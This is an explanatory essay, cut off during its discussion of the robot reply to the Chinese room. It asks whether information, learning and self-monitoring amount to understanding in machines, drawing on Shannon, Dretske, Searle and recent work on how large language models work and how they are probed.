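# How information processing, self-monitoring and learning differ from understanding in artificial systems

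## What is being distinguished, and the terms needed

Whether machines can understand anything is an old question in the philosophy of mind, and fluent chatbots have made it practical. Machines clearly carry information and improve with experience, and some track their own states. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these capacities, alone or together, amount to understanding, or even to intentionality, the property of being about something.

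A sensor at a tide station measures the height of the sea every six minutes. Each reading carries information about the water level because it reduces a reader's uncertainty about that level. A program uses years of these readings to adjust its coefficients until it can forecast the next day's high and low water. Its forecasts improve as the records grow, which is learning in the ordinary engineering sense. Another module tracks the errors in recent forecasts and prints a margin beside each new one, such as 3.2 metres, give or take 0.1. The margin widens after a run of storms has made the forecasts less accurate. This is a modest form of self-monitoring, in which a system registers its own states and uses what it registers.

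Most people would deny that the station understands tides, but they would disagree about what it lacks. Some would say it lacks intentionality, since "3.2" is about the sea only because the harbour staff read it that way. Others would say it lacks understanding of the subject matter, because the program has no grasp of why the water moves. If engineers dredged the harbour mouth, it would keep forecasting from the old records until new ones corrected it. Someone else might say it lacks understanding of language, because it prints the words "high water" without knowing what they mean, or that it lacks consciousness, because there is nothing it is like to be a tide station. A machine might have one of these and still lack the others.

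### Aboutness and content

Intentionality is aboutness, as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) briefly define it in *Intentionality*. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that intentions are only one kind of state that has intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and fears, so the word does not mean acting on purpose. The modern usage goes back to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 proposed that intentionality distinguishes mental phenomena from physical ones. A state can have intentionality even if nothing real corresponds to it. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of the name "Zeus", which purports to refer to something but does not.

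The content of a state is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. Content is more fine-grained than reference, which is the thing picked out. For example, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theories which explain meaning by lawful correlation have trouble with misrepresentation, where a state is about something but gets it wrong. Suppose weed blocks the pipe of a harbour gauge, and its reading sticks at 2.1 metres while the sea stands at 3.2. The harbour staff call the reading wrong, but it still tracks the water in the pipe and is wrong only as a reading of the harbour.

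One explanation of why the number counts as a reading of the harbour is that people use it as one. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing gets from those who design or interpret it. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right, or, as Speaks puts it, aboutness that other intentional phenomena do not explain. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived intentionality with a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state. A worthless slug occasionally does the same, and the owners count that as an error. For years, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboa from the same metal stock as the quarter, so vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. If the owners ship the machine to Panama, the same physical state counts as correct for balboas and as a mistake for quarters. Only the owners'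 purposes have changed. Similarly, if someone bolts the float from the pier into a reservoir, 3.2 becomes a figure about drinking water.

Dennett and Haugeland find it persuasive that an artefact's intentionality must always be borrowed, however clever the artefact becomes, but they say this is not really an argument. They imagine an encyclopedia turned into a question-answering computer, which naive users might take for somebody to talk to while its designers still regard it as a tool. Dennett also rejected the idea that human thoughts have original intentionality. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion fails to establish that they lack it.

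### Understanding a language, understanding a subject, being conscious

Philosophers generally agree that understanding is the grasp of a meaning or of a subject matter, but they disagree about what that grasp consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing next to nothing else about rain. Understanding usually takes more work and involves seeing how things are connected. Even understanding why a cup of coffee spilled requires connecting the spill with the knee that knocked the table. Epistemologists also distinguish understanding why one thing happened from "objectual" understanding of a subject such as politics or tides, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes as directed at a whole body of information.

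Understanding a language is different from understanding a subject. A fisherman who reads no English may understand the tides on his own coast very well but be unable to use an English tide table. A translator may render a chapter on tides correctly without being able to explain why the largest ones follow a full or new moon. Theories of the two kinds of understanding have also developed separately. Epistemologists mostly leave languages and texts aside, while philosophers of language disagree about whether to explain meaning or understanding first. According to Rumfitt (1998), in *Meaning and understanding*, one influential school treats questions about meaning as questions about understanding, while its opponents first explain meaning through truth or inference and then describe understanding as the correct recovery of that meaning. The difference matters for systems that work on text,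 because a fluent paragraph about tides could be evidence that its producer understands the sentences, tides, both, or neither.

Neither accomplishment is the same as consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be in a state. A flash of insight feels like understanding but can accompany a hopeless theory, as often happens with conspiracy theories. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Most philosophers likewise hold that explaining how a state comes to be about something does not yet explain what it is like to be in that state.

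This separation is contested, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle and Galen Strawson derive intentionality from consciousness. If they are right, a machine without experience has no states that are about anything in their own right, whatever else it can do. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye instead explain conscious experience as a kind of representation.

### Arguing from a counterexample

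Much of the literature proceeds by counterexample. Someone proposes that a capacity is sufficient for understanding, and a critic describes a system that has the capacity but that most people would say understands nothing. One such system refutes the proposal, because a capacity is sufficient for understanding only if everything that has the capacity understands. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes Ned Block's "Blockhead" (1981), which holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. If Blockhead understands nothing, then good conversation is not sufficient for understanding. Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers Chinese questions by following rules for symbols he cannot read, is an argument of the same form.

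A case with C and without U refutes the claim that everything with C has U. People often conclude more from such a case, but it does not refute the claim that everything with U has C, or the claim that everything with C, D and E has U. For example, dry wood does not burn in a vacuum, so fuel is not sufficient for fire. Fire still requires fuel, though, and fuel, oxygen and a spark together make a fire, even though none of them does so alone.

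The tide station is a slightly stronger case because it processes information, learns and monitors itself. If it understands nothing, then having a little of each capacity is not enough for understanding. But its parts hardly interact. The error module can widen the margin of error but cannot trace a wrong prediction to a storm, and the program cannot use that margin to identify unreliable old records. A system with richer versions of these capacities, connected differently, would have to be judged separately.

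An opponent can also dispute the verdict and maintain that the station understands tides slightly, or deny that the imagined case resembles the system under discussion, as Millière and Buckner do with Blockhead. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only so much, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training material. Blockhead therefore describes existing chatbots poorly, though it still counts against treating conversation as proof of understanding.

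### Three views of what is missing

On one view, understanding needs a further ingredient that no amount of information, learning or self-monitoring supplies. Candidates include consciousness, a living body, contact with the things that words stand for, and original intentionality. The view is appealing because the tide station would still seem to be an instrument that people read, even with a thousand more modules. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued along these lines in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because its training data lacks the link between language and the world. Those who hold the view need to explain what their ingredient does. If two systems matched in behaviour and in every measurable detail of their workings, and only one had the ingredient, it is hard to see how anybody would find out which.

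Others think that the station already has the necessary components and only needs them organised differently. On this view, it would at some point understand tides if it had a model of the moon, the sea bed and the weather, used that model to make forecasts, corrected the model when the forecasts were wrong, and worked out in advance what dredging would do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) leave room for such a view in *Understanding Large Language Models*, where they deny that a simple training objective implies an absence of cognition. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes two kinds of understanding. He credits current models with functional understanding in bounded domains, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. If understanding depends on organisation,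 it is hard to specify which organisation counts without simply describing a human being.

Interpretationists set a weaker requirement. They hold that a system has beliefs and understanding if crediting it with them is the best way to explain and predict what it does, and that no hidden fact remains to be settled. According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever made a related argument in 2025 that people reliably and literally describe language models as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. The tide station fails the interpretationist standard because "it forecasts from past records" already predicts everything it does, and "it understands tides" adds nothing. In the view's favour, people judge one another in much the same way, without inspecting anyone's neurons. Blockhead is the hard case for the view, because treating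 Blockhead as a person would predict its conversation as well as it would predict a real person's.

Which evidence is relevant also depends on which of these views one takes. An interpretationist can rely on behaviour alone, but someone who thinks understanding depends on how a system is organised has to examine its internal workings.

### How a large language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common method of splitting text cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer,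 a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, drawing more from the relevant ones. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, are new for each input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

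At the end, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", most of the probability should fall on "be". Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete. Many current models handle images and sound the same way, by turning them into tokens.

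Pre-training gives the weights their values. Engineers run the network over a body of text, often trillions of words long, and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so a probability of 0.9 yields a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 yields about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

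Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Engineers train it further on prompts paired with good replies and on people's rankings of its own replies, and they train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin stresses that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it can't be removed like a separate filter. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Any apparent memory of earlier conversations comes from text that the surrounding software stores and feeds back into the model.

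A training objective specifies what counts as success, but not how the trained network achieves it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network that learned to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason or understand. Post-training also optimises for things besides prediction. The tide program had a single objective, small forecast errors, which it might meet by storing old tables or by recovering the rhythms of the moon and the sun. One would have to examine its internal workings to learn which.

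### Features, probes, interventions and circuits

Opening up an LLM means studying its activations. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent speaker continues with "are". A rule that copied the number of the nearest noun would give "is", so a model that reliably gets such sentences right probably keeps track of the plural subject somewhere.

A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for some property. If the vector at a certain layer has 4,000 numbers, it marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and plural subjects may push the point one way while singular subjects push it the other. (Usage varies: Millière and Buckner reserve "feature" for the property itself.)

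To look for such a direction, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. They collect sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activation vector a for each, and fit a direction w and a constant b so that w·a + b is positive for plurals and negative for singulars. They then test the probe on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, an engineer might be able to recover the phase of the moon from a by-product of the tide program's arithmetic that doesn't affect the forecast.

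An intervention tests whether a model uses information in its activations by changing them and observing the effect on the output. For instance, researchers can remove only the part of a that lies along w by replacing a with a − (a·w)w, where w has length 1. If the model's verbs then stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using the removed information. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and impaired its subject-verb agreement, which Millière and Buckner count as strong evidence of causal use.

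A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a procedure. A circuit for agreement might include parts that locate the subject and parts that carry its number to where the verb will go. Researchers have identified circuits for agreement and several other grammatical tasks. Millière and Buckner warn against reading too much into a successful probe and a successful intervention. Together they show that a pattern of activation carries information about number and affects the verb. Whether the pattern represents number, and so could misrepresent it, depends on what the pattern is supposed to do, which neither technique measures.

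## Information: what it measures and what it leaves out

When researchers report that a model's activations contain information about whether a sentence's subject is plural, they are using a term that the engineer Claude Shannon defined mathematically in 1948. Shannon was studying how to reproduce in one place a series of symbols chosen in another, but his measure applies to any two things that vary together. Philosophers later tried to base a theory of meaning on the same ideas.

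### Shannon's measure

Suppose a simple gauge in the harbour shows only "high" or "low", and that high and low water are equally likely. Before looking at it, the harbour master is as uncertain about the water as about the toss of a fair coin. Shannon's measure of average uncertainty about a source S is its entropy:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the source. For the harbour it comes to 1 bit, and for the throw of a fair die, with its six possibilities, to about 2.6 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal R reduces that uncertainty:

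I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

Here H(S | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once somebody has seen the signal.

If the gauge is wrong 10% of the time, whether the water is high or low, then either reading has a 0.9 probability of being correct. The remaining uncertainty, H(0.1), is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The gauge therefore carries 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits of information, compared with zero for a gauge that is wrong half the time.

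Suppose an electrician wires the gauge backwards, so that it is always wrong, reading "low" whenever the water is high. The reading leaves no uncertainty about the water level, so the gauge carries a full bit, nearly twice as much as the gauge that is right nine times in ten. Anyone who knows about the wiring can still navigate by it. Mutual information depends on how closely the readings and the water level vary together, so readings that are consistently wrong don't reduce it.

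The measure is also symmetric, so I(S; R) equals I(R; S). The sea carries as much information about the gauge as the gauge carries about the sea, although nobody thinks the sea is about the gauge. Because the measure is an average over all possible signals, it does not identify what any one of them conveys. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of two messages, one that his grandmother has had a stroke and another that his daughter is getting married. We can average the amount of information they carry, but not what they report.

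### Natural meaning and Dretske's definition

In everyday speech, people talk about what a single event indicates, as when they say that smoke means fire. In 1957, Paul Grice distinguished this natural meaning from the non-natural meaning of words. Scarantino (2015) explains in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that they differ mainly in whether they can be false. Someone can say "there is smoke" when there is none, but smoke cannot carry false natural information about fire. If people see a grey cloud from a theatre's fog machine and call the fire brigade, they have misinterpreted the cloud, which did not mean fire.

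Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* used probability to say what such a signal conveys. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The k matters because the same signal can convey more to one receiver than to another. In Scarantino's example, the news that John is at neither the gym nor the office reveals that he is at the bar only to someone who knew he had to be at one of the three.

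Dretske also requires the connection to be lawful. A thermometer in his room carries information about that room's temperature because it would have read differently if the room had been colder. It carries no information about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm.

Information in this sense cannot be false. If r carries the information that s is F, then given the laws and circumstances, r cannot occur unless s is F. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. The weed-blocked gauge carries no information about the harbour's level. But a harbour master who trusts its reading has a false belief, which is possible because a belief keeps its content even when the world doesn't match it.

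Oddly, this definition implies that when the gauge with the crossed wires reads "low", it carries the information that the water is high. Dretske has replaced an average with a definite proposition, but it need not be the one meant by the people who labelled the dial.

### Must the probability be 1?

By Dretske's definition, the gauge that errs 10% of the time carries no information that the water is high, even when it correctly shows "high". This seems too strict, since the gauge carries 0.53 bits. One of Dretske's three reasons for requiring certainty was that, with any lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but not together. With a threshold of 90%, for example, this would happen if a signal made it 91% likely that the water is high and 91% likely that the wind is onshore, but less than 90% likely that both are true.

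Another was what he called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Suppose a radio link relays the gauge's readings and itself gets one in ten wrong. The message that arrives is right when the gauge and the link are both right or both wrong, so its probability of being right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If carrying information required only 90% reliability, the gauge and the radio link would each meet the threshold but the whole chain would not, which would violate the principle.

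Dretske's third reason rests on his definition of knowledge as belief caused by information. A person who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones cannot know, without looking, that it is red. Dretske saw no reason to count a 94% probability as information if it is not enough for knowledge, and any other cut-off below 100% would be arbitrary.

Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, replied that the requirement removes the theory from the real world. Particle counters always miss some particles and register some that are not there, yet it would be absurd to say that experiments with them convey no information. Physicists have reported standard errors with their measurements since the nineteenth century because they cannot eliminate all error. Against the xerox principle, Suppes thought that information decays as it passes from one source to another, and that people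 expect it to. The relay is an example of this decay, since its output still carries about 0.32 bits about the tide, down from 0.53. He also accepted the result about conjunctions as an ordinary fact about probability, since a conclusion becomes more doubtful the more separate premises it needs.

Dretske argued in defence that every judgement about information holds some conditions fixed. Engineers assessing a voltmeter, for example, ignore the possibility that a spring inside it might suddenly behave like putty. He called such background assumptions channel conditions and compared them with the air people ignore when they call a room empty. He admitted that the choice of what to ignore is partly pragmatic. This defence handles freak failures like the spring's but not errors that occur all the time. Scarantino gives the example of a doorbell in a street where children ring and run away. Nobody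 could treat the children as a fixed condition, so the bell never makes it certain that a visitor is at the door.

Scarantino's own definition drops the demand for certainty. A signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes that state's probability, relative to some background data. The size of the change is

log₂ [ P(s is F | r, d) / P(s is F | d) ]

where d stands for the data. When the unreliable gauge shows "high", the probability of high water goes from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.85 bits, and the probability of low water goes from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −2.32 bits. Since the reading is right nine times in ten, the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, which is 0.53 again. Shannon's quantity is the average of these smaller ones.

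Brian Skyrms proposed in 2010 that the content of a signal is the list of such changes, here ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩. Scarantino objects that this list does not identify the states whose probabilities have changed, so two signals about entirely different things could have the same content. It also omits the final probabilities, which are what a receiver usually wants. A tsunami may still be very unlikely after an alarm raises its probability tenfold. Scarantino's version of content therefore names each state and gives both the change in its probability and its final probability. Ruth Millikan, who helped start the move towards probabilities in 2000, later gave them up for a theory based on patterns that repeat non-accidentally.

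The weaker definition fits the way scientists talk about alarm calls, animal tracks and facial expressions much better than Dretske's does. Scarantino acknowledges that a belief caused by information in this weaker sense may not be knowledge, and that the information a signal carries depends on the background data. Once those data are given, though, the information is as objective as the support that evidence lends a hypothesis.

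Neither definition allows for misrepresentation. A reading of "high" at low water is misleading evidence, but it does raise the probability of high water, so the information that high water is now more probable is correct. The weaker definition is also very easy to satisfy. The sound of a smoke alarm raises the probability of a fire, of burnt toast, and of someone being at home, so it carries information about all three. By the same definition, a set of activations carries information about anything a probe can read from it better than chance.

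### From instruments to believers

Dretske regarded information as the raw material of minds, present in the world before anyone was there to interpret it. He never claimed that carrying information was the same as believing something, and he tried to say what a system must do with information to have beliefs.

One requirement is to discard most of the information. Dretske contrasts a photograph of a cup of coffee with the sentence "The cup has coffee in it". The sentence carries this information in what he calls digital form, with nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee. The photograph carries it in analogue form, embedded in details about how much coffee there is and what shape the cup has. Engineers use these words differently, and a digital camera's file would still count as analogue in Dretske's sense.

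On Dretske's account, perception delivers information in analogue form, and concepts convert it into digital form. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see 28 people without believing that there are 28, because the experience contained the number but the person did not extract it. A program that recognises the letter A has to discard the size, slant and colour of each example and produce the same internal result for all of them. If it only passed on what it received, it would not be recognising anything. By this standard, the tide station only relays information when it reports "3.2", while a lamp that lights whenever the water passes three metres performs a very simple conversion.

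Few people would say that the lamp believes the water is high, although John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was willing to credit thermostats with beliefs. Dretske explains this by arguing that intentionality comes in degrees and that instruments have only the lowest. A person can believe something about Hesperus without believing it about Phosphorus, even though both names refer to Venus, and Dretske argues that information is selective in a similar but more limited way. Suppose every sphere in a room happens to be plastic. A detector that responds to shape carries the information that an object is spherical but not that it is plastic, because only the shape is lawfully connected to its response. He calls this the first order of intentionality and accepts that voltmeters, thermometers and radios have it.

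Carrying information falls short of belief in two ways. First, when a law connects two properties, a signal cannot carry information about the first without also carrying information about the second. Water always contains oxygen atoms, so a signal that carries the information that a glass holds water also carries the information that it holds oxygen atoms. But a child can believe that the glass holds water and have no opinion about oxygen atoms. Second, as described above, a belief can be false.

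Dretske thought that learning could close both gaps. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in a desert. No one assigns functions to neurons in this way, but learning can have a similar effect. A child who sees many birds and non-birds, and is corrected when she misnames them, develops an internal state that responds to birds. If she later points at an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so she has misrepresented it. The finer grain comes from the properties she has become sensitive to. Everything she learned to call "water" contained oxygen atoms, but she does not call rust or air "water", so she did not learn to recognise oxygen.

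### The frog, the fly and the bee

The main difficulty for this programme is explaining error. For example, a cell in the frog's visual system fires when a fly passes, and the frog's tongue shoots out. Occasionally the cell fires at a bee. We would naturally say that the cell signals flies and that firing at a bee is a mistake. But a theory that explains content through causes or information has to justify saying that the cell signals only flies, because bees also make it fire.

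The simplest such theory says that a symbol denotes whatever causes it. Robert Cummins discusses this "crude causal theory" in *Covariance II*, a chapter on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Both flies and bees cause the cell to fire, so on this theory the cell means "fly-or-bee", and firing at a bee is not an error. The same applies to anything else that could set the cell off, such as a pellet on a string, because each apparent error just adds another item to what the cell means. A state that means whatever causes it can therefore never misrepresent anything. This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "fly-or-bee".

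Dretske's definition of information leads to the same conclusion. Suppose 95 of every 100 firings are at flies and five are at bees. Given a firing, the probability of a fly is 0.95, and the probability of a fly or a bee is 1. The firing therefore does not carry the information that there is a fly, even when there is one, but it always carries the information that there is a fly or a bee.

Lowering the threshold to 0.9 doesn't settle what the cell means. A firing would then count as signalling a fly, which would make a bee an error, but it would equally count as signalling "a fly or a bee", and the probabilities don't determine which of these two contents the cell has. The probabilities also depend on where the frog lives. If someone moved it to a meadow where bees outnumbered flies by 95 to five, the same cell would come to mean bee, and firing at a fly would be an error.

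Another suggestion is that the cell means whatever makes it fire in good conditions, with clear light and the insect close by. Firing at a bee at dusk could then count as an error. But some bees look like flies to a frog in any light. To exclude those bees from what the cell means, we would have to define good conditions as those in which the frog is not mistaken, but the theory was supposed to explain what a mistake is.

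Dretske's appeal to learning faces a similar problem. An aeroplane that fools the child after her lessons would probably have fooled her during them, had one flown over, so it is hard to see why the lessons gave her a state that means bird rather than bird-or-aeroplane. The obvious answer is that her teacher would have corrected her. This is a good answer, but it relies on what the state was supposed to do as well as on information. Most attempts to solve the problem likewise appeal to function, with natural selection playing the teacher's role in the frog's case.

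Defenders of the informational approach can accept this and still hold that information is an ingredient of content. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, argues that the content of cognitive states derives from informational origins, and ranks the move from information to meaning among the major successes of late twentieth-century thought. Dretske himself came to emphasize error, and Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes him as treating the power to misrepresent as what matters. Plausibly, a cell whose firings had no connection with flies could never have acquired the job of signalling them. The claim is less secure for other contents. No thought carries information about Zeus, since there is no Zeus for it to depend on, so the theory needs to explain thoughts about Zeus as built from simpler ones that did begin with information.

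### Dretske's case against computers

If content grows out of information that a system has learned to use, we can ask what a computer's symbols mean to the computer. Dretske argued in a 1985 address, "Machines and the Mental", that they mean nothing to it, because computers lack something essential to thought itself. He didn't base this on the usual list of things machines can't do, since lacking a particular ability need not rule out a mind. People who speak no Turkish can still think, and people who never learned calculus can still love.

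Dretske argues that the meanings of a computer's symbols do not affect what the computer does. He had earlier described a friend who announces himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. The pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived, and the same pattern causes the person inside to believe it, so it makes sense to say that the information caused the belief. The knocks may also frighten a fly off the door, but any equally loud knocks would have done that, so the information did not cause the fly to leave. Similarly, a machine that adds 2 and 9 responds to voltages, and it would go through the same steps if its owners took those voltages to stand for house numbers, or for nothing. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) concludes that computers do not even do arithmetic, because they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical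 meanings.

A neuron also responds only to voltages and chemicals, so the physical workings alone cannot be what separates a person from a program. According to Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Dretske thinks the program lacks a causal connection between signs and the things they signify. A program may store a statement that dogs are animals, but no dog has played a part in producing it. A person's thought of dogs came from seeing and hearing dogs, or could be prompted by doing so.

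Hauser, whose 1991 essay defends the claim that his calculator thinks, doubts that meaning needs as much perception as Dretske requires. People blind from birth can talk about red fire engines and know that red is a colour, and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, surely meant something by most of the words in her books. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske's view, since nobody perceives them and they cause nothing. Meaning two by "2" may require being able to apply the numeral to pairs of things. If so, Hauser argues, a calculator that can count key presses has enough contact with the world for its numerals to have meaning.

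That last step is too hasty, because a calculator can count its key presses without having learned to use the count for anything. The objection about perception is stronger, but Dretske can still reply that some words need direct contact with things and the rest can get their meaning from those words. Either way, his argument does not separate machines as such from minds. Hauser quotes him as requiring only that some of a machine's symbols be "actual signs of the conditions they signify", and the tide station's "3.2" is such a sign whenever the pipe is clear.

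## The Chinese room and the dispute over original intentionality

Dretske argued that a computer's symbols lack the right connection to the things they stand for, a connection that better sensors might supply. Five years earlier, John Searle had made the broader claim that no machine understands anything merely by running the right program.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, responded to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people would conclude that he did not eat it, although this is not in the story. Schank's programs could reach the same conclusion because they stored a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts inferred that the programs literally understood the stories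 and explained how people understand them. Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses programs only as tools for studying the mind.

### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room where people pass him three batches of Chinese writing. The second and third batches come with rules in English for matching symbols across batches and choosing which symbols to pass back. He calls the rules formal, meaning that he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he returns answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers look just like a native speaker's.

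The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. They would rate his English and Chinese answers equally, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. He answers the Chinese questions as Schank's computer would, by running a program. Searle concludes that running the program isn't enough for a computer to understand Chinese, because he can run it without understanding Chinese himself.

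The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Alan Turing had imagined a similar arrangement in 1948. His "paper machine" was a set of written instructions that would let someone who had never heard of chess produce moves in a game. Searle added the question of what such a person understands.

Searle expected critics to say that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, and said he understood English better than French and French better than German. But he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought the computer didn't either. He dismissed remarks such as "the door knows when to open" as metaphors, which come naturally because tools extend human purposes.

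In 1984 Searle presented the wider argument in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The Chinese room supports premise 3 because the man seems to have all the form (Searle's "syntax") and none of the content (his "semantics").

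Searle's conclusion does not rule out thinking machines. He held that brains are machines and that people could in principle build another thinking machine by duplicating the brain's relevant causal powers. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could produce intentionality, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. But he described the relevant powers only as the ones that produce intentionality, so his account provides no way to check whether a machine has them.

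### Is a running program purely formal?

Some critics attack premise 1, arguing that a program printed on paper may be purely formal, but a running program is a chain of physical causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are purely formal, form does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. This argument fails because following a recipe involves real flour and a real oven.

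Someone who followed every step of a cake recipe with wet sand instead of flour would not get a cake, and Searle thinks the material matters for minds too. The same program could run on silicon or on water pipes, so if only one of them understood, the program could not explain the difference. His opponents think understanding is more like chess, in which a move is real whether the pieces are ivory or patterns of voltage. The fact that running programs are physical does not settle which comparison is right.

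### The system around the man

Advocates of the most common reply, the "systems reply", accept that the man does not understand Chinese but deny that this supports premise 3. The man plays the part of a computer's central processor, and they say that the whole system, which also includes the rule books, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper, does understand. No single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, so the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the whole system fails to understand it.

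Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system, because it is only a part of him.

This answer relies on the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, which is no safer than inferring from part to whole. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even though the catcher cannot. Another critic, Cole, suggests asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. So if anyone understands the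 questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about that person. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply because the running program would create the new mind, much as one games console can create two characters with incompatible personalities.

Searle had considered the possibility of a second subsystem in the man's head. He said that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But his opponents deny that the Chinese subsystem knows only this, so Searle cannot simply assume that it does.

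He also objected that the systems reply makes understanding far too common. His stomach processes information at some level of description, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports his complaint that "mind is everywhere" if the reply is correct. The stomach is a poor parallel because the room gives answers to people who don't already have them, whereas anyone interpreting digestion as a conversation in Chinese would have to work out the answers first and then assign them to states of the stomach.

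Searle has a stronger point when he asks why anyone should believe that the system understands. His opponents' main reason is that it produces the right answers, but the thought experiment was meant to question whether right answers are enough. Many people share his doubt. In a story that Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. It seems odd to say that the stadium understood Portuguese, but that reaction is not an argument. Neither the man's ignorance nor the systems reply therefore settles whether premise 3 is true.

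### Robots, water pipes and other people

The robot reply accepts all three premises but denies that the conclusion applies to a computer with a body. A child learns what hamburgers are by seeing them, making them and eating them. If engineers put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, the computer's symbols might acquire meaning in a similar way. Searle noted that this reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match.

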